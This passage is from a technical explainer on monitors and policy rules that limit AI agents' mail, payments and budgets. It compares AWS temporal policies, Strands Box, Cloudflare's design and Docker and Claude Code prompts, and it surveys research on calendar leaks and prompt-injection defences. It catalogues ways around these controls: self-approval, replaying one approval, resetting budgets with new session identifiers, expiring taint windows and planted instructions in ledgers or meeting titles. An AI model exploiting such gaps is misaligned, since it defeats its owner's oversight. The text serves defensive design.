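An approval for 100 shares therefore doesn't cover 1,000. The rule doesn't compare prices, so if the sale tool accepts a price, the agent could sell at half what the approver had in mind. The rule also relies entirely on the approval tool, because the event records the agent as the principal that called the tool, not the person who approved the sale. If the agent can answer the tool's question itself, it can approve its own sales.

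AWS warns that `count` counts events, not distinct people, so a firm that wants two partners to approve each large payment can't rely on it. One partner approving twice would satisfy the condition.

### One approval, many sales

AWS defines `formerly` as a test of whether a matching event happened in the window. Selling the shares doesn't remove the approval from the history, so the test keeps succeeding. For the rest of the hour, the agent can sell another 100 shares of the same stock any number of times.

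AWS's sample one-time approval, described earlier, uses `since`, and here it would permit a sale if no identical sale has completed since the latest approval. Counting offers two other repairs. The rule could allow one identical sale an hour, or it could compare two counts and require that the number of identical sales, including the proposed one, not exceed the number of approvals. The table gives each rule's answer after the owner has approved one sale:

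| What happens next | `formerly` | `since` | One sale an hour | Sales ≤ approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent sells, then proposes the same sale again | allow | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| The agent proposes two identical sales at once | allow both | allow both | allow one | allow one |
| The sale goes through, the reply gets lost, and the agent retries | allow | allow | refuse | refuse |
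| The sale fails and the agent retries | allow | allow | refuse | refuse |
| The agent sells, the owner approves the same sale again, and the agent sells again | allow | allow | refuse | allow |

Comparing the counts works best. Its only error in the table is refusing a retry after a failed sale, so the owner has to approve the sale again. It never allows more sales than approvals in total, because each sale happens after its approval and so leaves the window later.

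For the same reason, it sometimes refuses a legitimate sale. Suppose the owner approves a sale at 9:00, the agent sells at 9:50, and the owner approves an identical sale at 10:05. If the agent tries to make the second sale at 10:06, the one-hour window contains one approval but two sales, so the gateway refuses until 10:50, when the first sale leaves the window. AWS also allows only three temporal operators per policy. The rule uses two counts, each containing a `formerly`. If every count and every `formerly` counts toward the limit, the rule needs four operators and exceeds it.

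None of these rules prevents semantic replay, because when the tool repeats an approval based on the owner's original decision, the repeat counts as a second approval.

### The outside-mail rule in Dogwood

The outside-mail rule has two halves, one for payments and one for mail. In a shortened notation that leaves out Dogwood's resource fields, the owner could write:

```
permit pay_invoice
when temporal {
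    formerly within 1h: find_supplier response
        where output.account == this call's account
};

forbid send_mail
when temporal {
    formerly within 24h: read_outside_mail request
    && formerly within 24h: read_private_file request
};
```

The payment half adapts an AWS example that lets an agent transfer money only to an account it has already looked up. This half does track a value, because the gateway compares the account in the payment with the accounts that the directory returned. It rejects a planted account number even if the agent tries to pay it. The rule is slightly stricter than the owner asked for, since it also requires a lookup in sessions without outside mail.

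This comparison works for account numbers because the agent copies them exactly. It would fail for a message the model has written, because adding a greeting would break the match. The mail half therefore uses two bits to record whether the session's history contains outside mail and whether it contains private files. Once both bits are set, the gateway refuses every mail, including one with the public price list. It also refuses a report the agent has reworded, which a text-matching monitor might miss.

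The two bits cover only the tools someone has listed. The example assumes separate tools for outside mail and private files, but the office's `read_mail` and `read_file` each handle both outside and private data. The tools could instead return a field giving the data's source, and the rule could match that field in the response. However, the gateway records the response only after the call completes, which reopens the race described earlier. The list can also exceed the service's policy quota. AWS allows 25 temporal policies per engine, and each pair of an outside source and a private source needs two operators. With one policy per pair, five sources of each kind use the whole quota.

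The bits also expire. AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation* describes a hospital's agent that loses access to outside services for the rest of the session after it opens a patient's chart. The block lasts that long only if the session is shorter than the rule's window. Sessions end after 24 hours without activity, so one that the assistant uses every morning can stay open all week. If the assistant reads a stranger's mail at 9:00 on Monday, that event is outside the window by 9:05 on Tuesday, though the text may still be in the model's context.

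Session history is also lost when an administrator adds or updates a temporal policy. AWS ends the engine's open sessions because the old history may not fit the new rules. The next call fails, and the application has to start a new session with an empty record. If it continues the same conversation, the stranger's words stay in the model's context, but the monitor no longer has a record that the assistant read them. To be safe, the application should clear the conversation when it starts the new session.

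Dogwood can also respond to refusals, as Chinaei's monitor does. In one AWS example, the gateway forbids transfers for three minutes after denying a balance lookup. The rule blocks only transfers, but because the block lasts a fixed time, an attacker can't evade it by making a few other calls first, as may be possible with Chinaei's rule.

### The budget rule and the session's name

The budget needs `sum`:

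```
forbid pay_invoice
when temporal {
    sum of input.amount
        over pay_invoice requests within 24h > 500
};
```

The sum includes the payment under review, so the gateway refuses the third $180 bill. AWS's example forbids any transfer that brings the total to the threshold or above, so with a threshold of 3,000, the third transfer of 1,000 fails.

In the full syntax, the rule pairs each amount with the time of its request. This is presumably why three identical payments count three times, which isn't possible with a shallow history. The rule also adds up whatever amounts the calls contain, so if the payment tool accepted negative amounts, the agent could lower its own total. The owner should therefore add an ordinary Cedar condition that rejects negative amounts.

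The sum covers one session. The calling application generates the session identifier and sends it with every request, and a new identifier starts a new sum at zero. AWS warns that a caller who controls the identifier can reset the limit, and it describes such limits as a way to shape cooperative behaviour. If ordinary program code sets the identifier and the model only proposes calls, a planted instruction can't change it. But an agent that can run shell commands and read the gateway's access token could send its own requests with a new identifier each time.

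The design works well for sub-agents inside Amazon's own services. When a request passes from the gateway to an agent and back, a signed token carries the session identifier and the original caller's identity, and the agents in between can't alter it. The payments of three sub-agents then count toward one total, as the office requires. But if each sub-agent calls the gateway directly under its own identity, the gateway keeps three histories, even if all three send the same identifier, and the firm could spend $1,500.

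Temporal policies work only when the gateway and all its targets are in the same AWS account and region. If a request passes through the firm's own servers, developers must add code to those servers to forward the token.

The daily budget and the taint rule also need sessions of different lengths. AWS recommends a new identifier for each conversation but suggests one stable identifier per user for daily budgets. That identifier determines which history every temporal rule applies to. If it changes with each conversation, the assistant gets another $500 whenever the owner starts a new chat. If it stays the same for each user, one outside mail and one private file block outgoing mail in every conversation for the next day. An office that wants a daily budget and per-conversation taint needs to keep one of the two records somewhere else, and the payment service is a natural place for the balance.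 The 24-hour limit on windows also rules out a monthly budget.

AWS also launched rate limiting together with Dogwood. *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* announces that the limits run in the gateway, on the principle that infrastructure should apply such controls to all agents alike. A rate limit restricts how fast calls arrive, which helps against runaway loops, but it doesn't add up the dollars in invoices.

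### Losing the analysis of the rules

AWS chose Cedar for agents partly because its policies can be analysed mathematically, as described earlier. InfoQ reports that temporal conditions can't be analysed this way, and that this is why AWS built a separate language instead of extending Cedar. A firm that adds one temporal rule can no longer have its whole policy set formally analysed. Checking also becomes slower as the history grows, because the engine may have to search more events.

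The loss matters because temporal rules are easy to get wrong. Changing a single word can make a budget miss payments in progress, as the three simultaneous $2,000 transfers showed. Administrators can still test a rule by logging its decisions without enforcing them, but this reveals mistakes only in situations that arise during the trial, whereas Cedar's analysis covers every possible request.

Amazon has since added a tool that may recover part of what was lost. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) describes a service, in preview since about the start of December, in which a language model drafts policies from a company's documents and tool logs. Automated reasoning then flags conflicting rules and finds routes to resources outside the agent's approved access. Before accepting a change, an administrator can see which recorded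 calls it would have blocked. It is unclear whether the reasoning covers temporal conditions or only the stateless part of a policy. Replaying recorded calls would help with both.

### Strands Box

A gateway records only the calls that pass through it, so a cloud gateway has no record of an agent on a developer's laptop opening a file with a shell command. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026) covers a free sandbox that AWS released in October 2026 to address this problem. The operating system confines the agent, and four checkpoints handle its shell commands, Python code, tool calls and network traffic. All four submit requests to a local Dogwood engine for authorization and write to one event history.

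A rule can forbid web requests after the agent has read a customer's file, whether it used a shell command or a Python script. Another can cap a payments service at $100 a day. A third can limit an incident-response agent to three Slack messages in ten minutes. If the agent tries to post a fourth, the refusal identifies the rule, so the agent can wait.

The engine doesn't check or record access to files that the owner grants directly in the configuration. If the owner granted the folder with the financial report this way, the agent could read the report without triggering the taint rule. Marc Brooker, an AWS engineer who wrote about the design, concedes that the checkpoints contain complex code and that a bug in it could let an agent bypass the policy. Strands Box is a developer preview and runs only on Macs with Apple chips.

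Firms that want to build on Dogwood without these products need a different interpreter for live authorization, because AWS offers its reference interpreter for testing the language. According to InfoQ, the operator must also supply trustworthy timestamps, authenticated events and durable storage, and must keep each customer's history separate. The history is sensitive because it contains the arguments of every call.

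### Cloudflare's ratchet

Cloudflare has published a design that deals with taint more thoroughly than Dogwood does, though it is a reference architecture and not a product (Silverlock, *The Agent Access Model*). When a task starts, the system takes an approved template for that kind of task and removes anything that the person behind the task isn't allowed to do. What remains is the task's ceiling, and nothing can raise it while the task runs.

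A mechanism called the Trust Ratchet then removes capabilities as the task goes on. The policy lists protected events, such as reading a customer ledger, and the capabilities that each one removes. When a tool returns protected data, the harness holds it back and takes these steps:

1. Record the new, narrower state in a shared store.
2. Stop or finish work that started under the old state, and close network connections that the new state forbids.
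3. Wait until the tool checks and the network checks have all confirmed the new state.
4. Release the data to the model, or keep it blocked if any confirmation is missing.

This order prevents the race condition that AWS leaves developers to handle, because the restriction applies before the model can act on the data. The narrower state also covers all of the task's work, has no time limit, and can't be cleared by any person. Work that needs a lost capability has to start as a new task, and protected data carried into that task keeps its classification unless an authorized step lowers it.

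In Silverlock's example, an agent compares a payment processor's report with two ledgers every night and posts a summary to the finance team. Once it reads the report, the agent loses access to the processor and its support desk. It then finds a note in one ledger with an instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The harness blocks the attachment, and the network separately blocks a direct connection. The summary can contain only a status and numeric totals, with no free text, so it can't carry the account history either.

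The strictness would make the office assistant tedious to use. After reading a stranger's mail, the assistant would have to lose its general mail permission for the rest of the task, so the owner would need a separate short task for each message. A template with a fixed reply form could make this bearable for questions about opening hours and price lists, but less so for ordinary correspondence.

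The model is weaker on one-time approvals and delegated budgets. A person may approve a risky action that is already within the ceiling on the task's capabilities, and the approval specifies the resource, scope and duration. It doesn't limit the number of uses, so a firm would have to add that limit to stop a second identical payment. The design also keeps no running total, so the ceiling limits which payments an agent may make but not how much they add up to.

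### Cost counters and permission prompts

Other toolkits include cost counters, but a product that lists "cost limits" may protect one total safely and leave another unprotected, as Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit did in Peng and Wu's purchasing test. A buyer should ask which totals the product checks and subtracts from in a single step.

Coding agents mostly rely on asking the user, and their prompts offer approvals of different lengths. Approving only the pending call comes closest to a one-time approval. A session approval works like an allowlist entry that lasts until the session ends. An "always" approval is an allowlist entry saved to disk, like the one Claude Code writes when the user chooses not to be asked again. The longer approvals don't include a count of uses or a total.

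Docker's agent runner shows how easily a short approval becomes a long one. It labels each call safe, destructive or unknown, and the session's mode decides what happens to calls that match no rule:

| Mode | Safe call | Destructive call | Unknown call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | ask | ask | ask |
| Balanced | allow | ask | ask |
| Restricted | allow | deny | deny |
| Autonomous | allow | allow | allow |

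At an approval prompt, the user can press B to switch the whole session to balanced mode or A to switch it to autonomous mode. If the owner runs the assistant in strict mode and gets a prompt for the first $180 bill, pressing A approves that bill and every later call that no rule blocks. Sub-agents inherit the session's mode, so they can pay the other two bills without a prompt.

An "ask" rule for payments in the agent's configuration doesn't prevent this, because the user's chosen mode overrides it. An "ask" rule that the user sets for the session does hold, as does a `tool_guard` hook, a program that the runner calls before it checks any permissions. If the hook asks for a fresh confirmation, an earlier approval can't replace it. A developer could also have the hook store the total paid so far, making it a small monitor with its own memory.

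The table compares the products and Cloudflare's design on the office's three limits.

| System | Outside mail | One-time approval | Shared budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCore temporal policies | Blocks listed tools after listed reads, for up to 24 hours; can match exact values such as account numbers | Yes, if the rule compares sales with approvals; AWS's `since` pattern admits simultaneous payments | Yes, within one session identifier and 24 hours |
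| Strands Box | The same operators, and it also records reads by shell and Python; misses files granted directly | The same operators | Yes, for calls that pass its checkpoints |
| Cloudflare's Agent Access Model (a design) | Removes capabilities from the whole task before the model sees the data | Fixed resource, scope and lifetime, but no number of uses | No running total |
| Docker's agent runner | No record of earlier reads, unless a hook keeps one | For the waiting call; one key extends it to the session | No running total, unless a hook keeps one |
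| Claude Code's permission list | No record of earlier reads | For the waiting call; "don't ask again" saves a lasting entry | No running total |

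## Rules that no record of a single run can enforce

A better record of each session would close most of the gaps in these products. But even a monitor that recorded every call, argument and result would miss some violations, because they depend on what the agent would have done in a different run.

### One bad trace, or a set of them

One run is enough to show that a system violates a safety property. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) describes rules about all the runs a system can produce. For example, if each run's mean response time must be under one second, an auditor can check the runs one at a time. If the limit applies to the mean over all runs, the auditor can't judge a run on its own, because a slow run is acceptable if enough others are fast.

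A trace property is a set of permitted traces. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, and each member set describes a permitted system. If at most *k* traces always suffice to prove a violation, it is a *k*-safety hyperproperty. An ordinary safety property is the case *k* = 1.

A record that covers several runs is enough to enforce some of these rules. In one of Clarkson and Schneider's examples, a system splits a secret into *k* shares and must not reveal all of them across its runs. A monitor that keeps its record from one run to the next can refuse to release the last share, just as a balance kept between sessions enforces a daily budget.

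Noninterference is the rule that secret inputs must not affect what outsiders observe. Showing a violation requires two runs with the same public inputs and different secrets, in which outsiders observe different things. Usually only one of those runs happens, so keeping a longer record of it doesn't help.

All three of the owner's rules are safety properties, but the outside-mail rule is meant to keep strangers from influencing where private data goes, which is closer to noninterference. Whether a stranger did so depends on what the assistant would have sent if the mail had been different.

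Taint tracking instead checks whether untrusted data entered the session before the call, which can be determined from a single trace. This test is stricter, because the monitor also blocks some emails that the stranger did not influence.

### Free slots and secret reasons

Pandey and colleagues give an example in which the rule itself compares two runs. A user asks an assistant to find a time for a team meeting and allows it to share when the user is free or busy, but not why. Consider two runs in which the calendar has the same free slots:

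| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Free slots | 10 and 11, among others | the same |
| Reason another slot is busy | ordinary meeting | confidential interview |
| Slot the assistant offers | 10 | 11 |

Both offers are true and contain only permitted information. But a colleague who knows that the assistant always behaves this way can infer from the offer of slot 11 that the user has a confidential interview.

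The rule that the assistant breaks says that for any two runs *t* and *t*′,

if low(*t*) = low(*t*′) and *D*(hi(*t*)) = *D*(hi(*t*′)), then *α*(obs(*t*)) = *α*(obs(*t*′))

Here low is the user's request and other public input, and hi is the private context, including the reasons. *D* reduces that context to the part the assistant may share, the free and busy slots. obs is the disclosure, and *α* keeps the parts of it that matter to the policy, such as the slots offered, any reason given and the recipient. The rule therefore requires the same offer whenever the request and the free slots are the same.

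An assistant that writes "I have an interview at nine" makes a simpler mistake, which a monitor that can interpret the sentence can find in one run. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that fixed structural rules can't express such limits on content, and that a language model used as a checker may miss a cleverly worded reference to a doctor's appointment.

### Why one run is never enough

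A monitor that judges each run separately cannot catch the calendar leak without raising false alarms. Any run could come from a system that produces no other. Such a system obeys the rule, because the rule can compare the run only with itself, and a run always agrees with itself. A monitor that never raises a false alarm must therefore let every run through, including runs A and B, so it never detects a violation.

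The proof holds however much memory or intelligence the monitor has, so neither a complete log nor a better model helps. If a monitor that sees only a single run catches such violations, it must also flag some runs that break no rule.

A session label can prevent the leak by refusing every disclosure once the assistant has read the private reasons, but then the assistant can't arrange a meeting. If the owner adds an exception that lets the assistant share free slots, information about the reasons leaks through that exception.

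A monitor that tracks labelled values also detects no violation, because the offer contains only a free slot. The reason affects the choice without appearing in the message. This is an implicit flow, which Costa and colleagues exclude from the guarantee of FIDES.

Prevention is easier than detection here. Pandey and colleagues suggest producing each disclosure using only the permitted information. For example, a program could give the model that writes the offer only a grid of free and busy slots. This takes an extra model run, and the assistant can no longer use the reasons for the busy slots to help the user, such as by leaving an hour free after the interview. The owner could also require the assistant to offer the earliest free slot. A monitor can check that rule from a single run, but the assistant then has no choice of slot.

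### What models and monitors missed

Pandey and colleagues tested whether language models notice the leak. They turned the two runs into ten scenarios, gave each to nine models three times, and asked the models to approve or block each action separately. The controls were a harmless pair of runs, in which the assistant offers the same slot both times, and an action that plainly forwards data to an outsider.

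| What the model judged | Times it blocked or flagged something, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Leaking pair, one action at a time | 0 for eight models, 3 for Kimi-K2.6 |
| Harmless pair, one action at a time | 0 for seven models, 1 for Kimi-K2.6, 2 for DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| Plain forwarding to an outsider | 30 for all nine |
| Leaking pair, both runs together | 30 for eight models, 17 for Llama-4-Maverick |

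Kimi's three blocks probably reflect general caution, since it also blocked a harmless run. In the bottom row, most models can recognize the leak once they have both runs. This is weaker evidence of how a real monitor would do, because the researchers supplied a pair that differed only in the hidden reason. In practice, somebody would have to find or create that second run.

They also compared six existing safeguards with a list of eight kinds of authorization failure, working from the published designs without running the software. Asking a person about each tool covered none of the eight. RTBAS covered three, CaMeL five, and FIDES and SafeFlow seven each, and all six safeguards missed the calendar leak.

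Another experiment tested a failure that can be detected from a single run. The user had consented to a limited total disclosure from the calendar, and each step was permissible by itself. Without a guard, an agent running on Qwen3-30B exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that compared each action with the declared purpose left 20 failures, a difference that chance could explain. A guard that tracked cumulative disclosure left none and blocked nothing in 120 harmless runs. A running record is enough to enforce this consent limit, which works like a budget. An agent running on Gemma-4 never exceeded the limit, even without a guard.

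Finally, they looked for the calendar leak in Claude Sonnet 4.6 by keeping the free slots fixed and changing the hidden reason. They found no leak in 80 runs, so the true rate is probably below 3.7%. Their first analysis had reported a significant leak, but when they read the messages, they found that the assistant had offered the same slots in both conditions and that their program had counted an incidental difference in wording. An auditor who chooses the wrong *α* will find leaks that don't exist or overlook real ones.

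### Comparing runs of a random system

Clarkson and Schneider describe how an ordinary monitor can compare runs. If two copies of a system run side by side, a rule about pairs of runs becomes a safety property of the combined system. One copy of the assistant could read the real reasons while the other reads blanks, and the monitor would refuse any offer on which the two copies disagreed.

A monitor that relies on past runs must store every trace and keep checking the growing collection, as *The Complexity of Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2021) explains. A thousand runs make 499,500 pairs, and few of those pairs would have the same free slots. According to *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (2025), no finite collection of traces can settle some rules. For example, a rule might require every run to have a matching run without secrets. An auditor who hasn't found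 the match can't conclude that it doesn't exist.

Language models add another difficulty, because two runs can differ by chance. An assistant that picks a free slot at random leaks nothing, although its offers vary. The rule should therefore require that the probability of each offer, given the free slots, not depend on the reason. One run can't show whether an assistant follows this rule, since a safe assistant and a leaky one may both offer slot 11. More runs provide evidence but never certainty, because a leaky assistant can behave almost exactly like a safe one.

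Suppose the assistant offers slot 10 half the time when the user has an ordinary meeting and 60% of the time when the user has an interview. At the usual 5% significance level, an auditor needs about 390 runs of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the interview rate is 51% instead, the auditor needs about 39,000 of each kind.

Sutherland (2026), in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable*, proves a more general limit for continuous data. If a test's false-alarm rate settles at a chosen level as the data grows, there is some real dependence that the test detects hardly more often than it raises false alarms, however much data it gets. The calendar avoids this worst case because a week has a finite number of free and busy patterns, so an auditor can test each pattern separately, or fix one and vary only the reason, as Pandey and colleagues did. A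 test on finitely many runs can still miss a small leak.

Some defences against prompt injection already compare runs while the agent works. *AttriGuard* (2026) repeats a step with a version of the context that gives outside text less control over the model, and blocks a proposed call if the repeat produces no close match. Requiring identical calls would block too much, since a model may word the same summary differently each time. *AgentSentry* (2026), a different system from Agent-Sentry, repeats a step several times with the user's input masked or intact and the outside content cleaned or left alone. AttriGuard and AgentSentry both look for planted instructions. In the calendar case, a guard that tolerates harmless variation might also accept slot 11 in place of slot 10.

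An auditor with access to the model's probabilities can avoid some of the sampling. In *Counterfactual Likelihood Tests for Indirect Influence in Private Reasoning Channels*, Lorup (2026) studied a model in which one role reasons privately and another checks its public statements. Lorup replaced the private text with an unrelated passage, changed nothing else, and measured whether the checker's words became less likely. The test found influence in 54.4% of cases when the checker could read the private text and 13.6% when it couldn't do so directly. A search for shared phrases reported 84% leakage even without direct access, because both roles derived the same facts independently. In the calendar example, an auditor could replace the interview with an ordinary meeting and measure how the probability of the offered slot changes. The result would apply only to that calendar and that pair of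 reasons.

### Proving a rule before the agent runs

A proof about an agent's design can cover all its runs. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* takes this approach for agents that fix their plan before reading anything untrusted. Noninterference would be too strict even for these agents, because a calendar assistant that answers meeting requests from anyone has to disclose the user's availability. A declassification policy would have to spell out what the agent may release for every task.

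The paper instead compares the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys planted instructions. The agent is secure if an attacker can't learn anything from it that the reference agent wouldn't also reveal. A stranger who plants "send your calendar" learns nothing extra, because a genuine meeting request would have produced the same reply. An instruction to add a password reset code causes a leak, because the reference agent never sends one.

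One theorem shows that a simple taint rule can guarantee this property. Every plan is secure if, as soon as the agent reads something untrusted, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that a planted instruction could call. The theorem assumes that each planted instruction triggers a single call, that the moment the model obeys doesn't depend on secrets, and that the attacker sees messages but not their timing. A rule about one run can therefore enforce a rule about pairs of runs, but only by being stricter. Comparing runs doesn't measure usefulness, so a monitor that refuses everything also passes.

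Even an approval of one exact call can leak private information through timing. Suppose the owner approves a particular reply, and a planted instruction tells the agent to send a private value immediately. If the value differs from the approved reply, the monitor blocks it and the reply goes out on schedule. If they match, the monitor allows the planted call, and the same message arrives one step early. An attacker who times the message learns whether the private value equals the reply, although the agent sent only what the owner approved.

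### Purposes

Privacy rules often limit the purposes information may be used for. The simplest such rules specify which tool may receive which fact, and a record of one run is enough to check them. For example, a rule might allow a phone number to go to the tool that notifies a customer but not into a payment note.

*ToolPrivacyBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) built 2,150 tasks with rules of this kind and tested nine agents without any attacker. On the tasks written around private data, the agents scored between 92 and 98 out of 100 for completing the work, yet they often passed on facts that a tool didn't need. Forbidden disclosures were most common in support tickets, where the agents made them at 51% of opportunities, and in handovers to other teams, where the rate was 35%. A monitor could enforce such rules on structured fields, but free-text notes are harder because the monitor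 has to recognize a private fact in any wording.

Other purpose rules concern why somebody acted. *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2011) describes a physician who sends a patient's record to a private practice that the physician owns. The practice analyses X-rays, so the purpose could be treatment, which American health privacy law allows, or profit. The same actions fit both purposes, so an auditor who sees only the actions can never be sure which one applied.

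The auditor can sometimes rule a purpose out. If the physician sent the record before taking the X-ray, the practice had nothing to analyse, so the transfer couldn't have been for treatment. Tschantz and colleagues generalize this by modelling the best plans for a permitted purpose and checking whether any contains the recorded actions. An agent's monitor could use the same method to refuse calls that serve no permitted purpose, provided somebody can model the task well enough.

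### Rules, labels and approvals that people get wrong

A monitor can't enforce a rule that nobody wrote. The office's outside-mail rule limits the assistant only after it has read outside mail. Before then, the assistant could misread a request and send the financial report to the wrong customer without breaking any of the three rules. The calendar rule has the same weakness, because people must choose *D* and *α*, and a disclosure that *α* doesn't capture doesn't count as a violation.

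Formal proofs depend on such choices too. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that its monitor cuts dangerous paths between data and actions, but only the paths that developers have described. Developers must also declare that each protective measure closes its path, and no automatic check can verify that declaration.

Wrong labels cause similar failures. If the owner labels the calendar trusted because it belongs to the firm, but it accepts invitations from outsiders, a stranger can plant an instruction in a meeting title without tainting the session.

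The monitor also can't check whether an approver made a good decision. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) points out that the same action can be legitimate or a violation depending on who authorized it and for what purpose. If the owner approves a $240 invoice for goods that never arrived, the monitor correctly allows the payment because the call matches the approval and the balance covers it.
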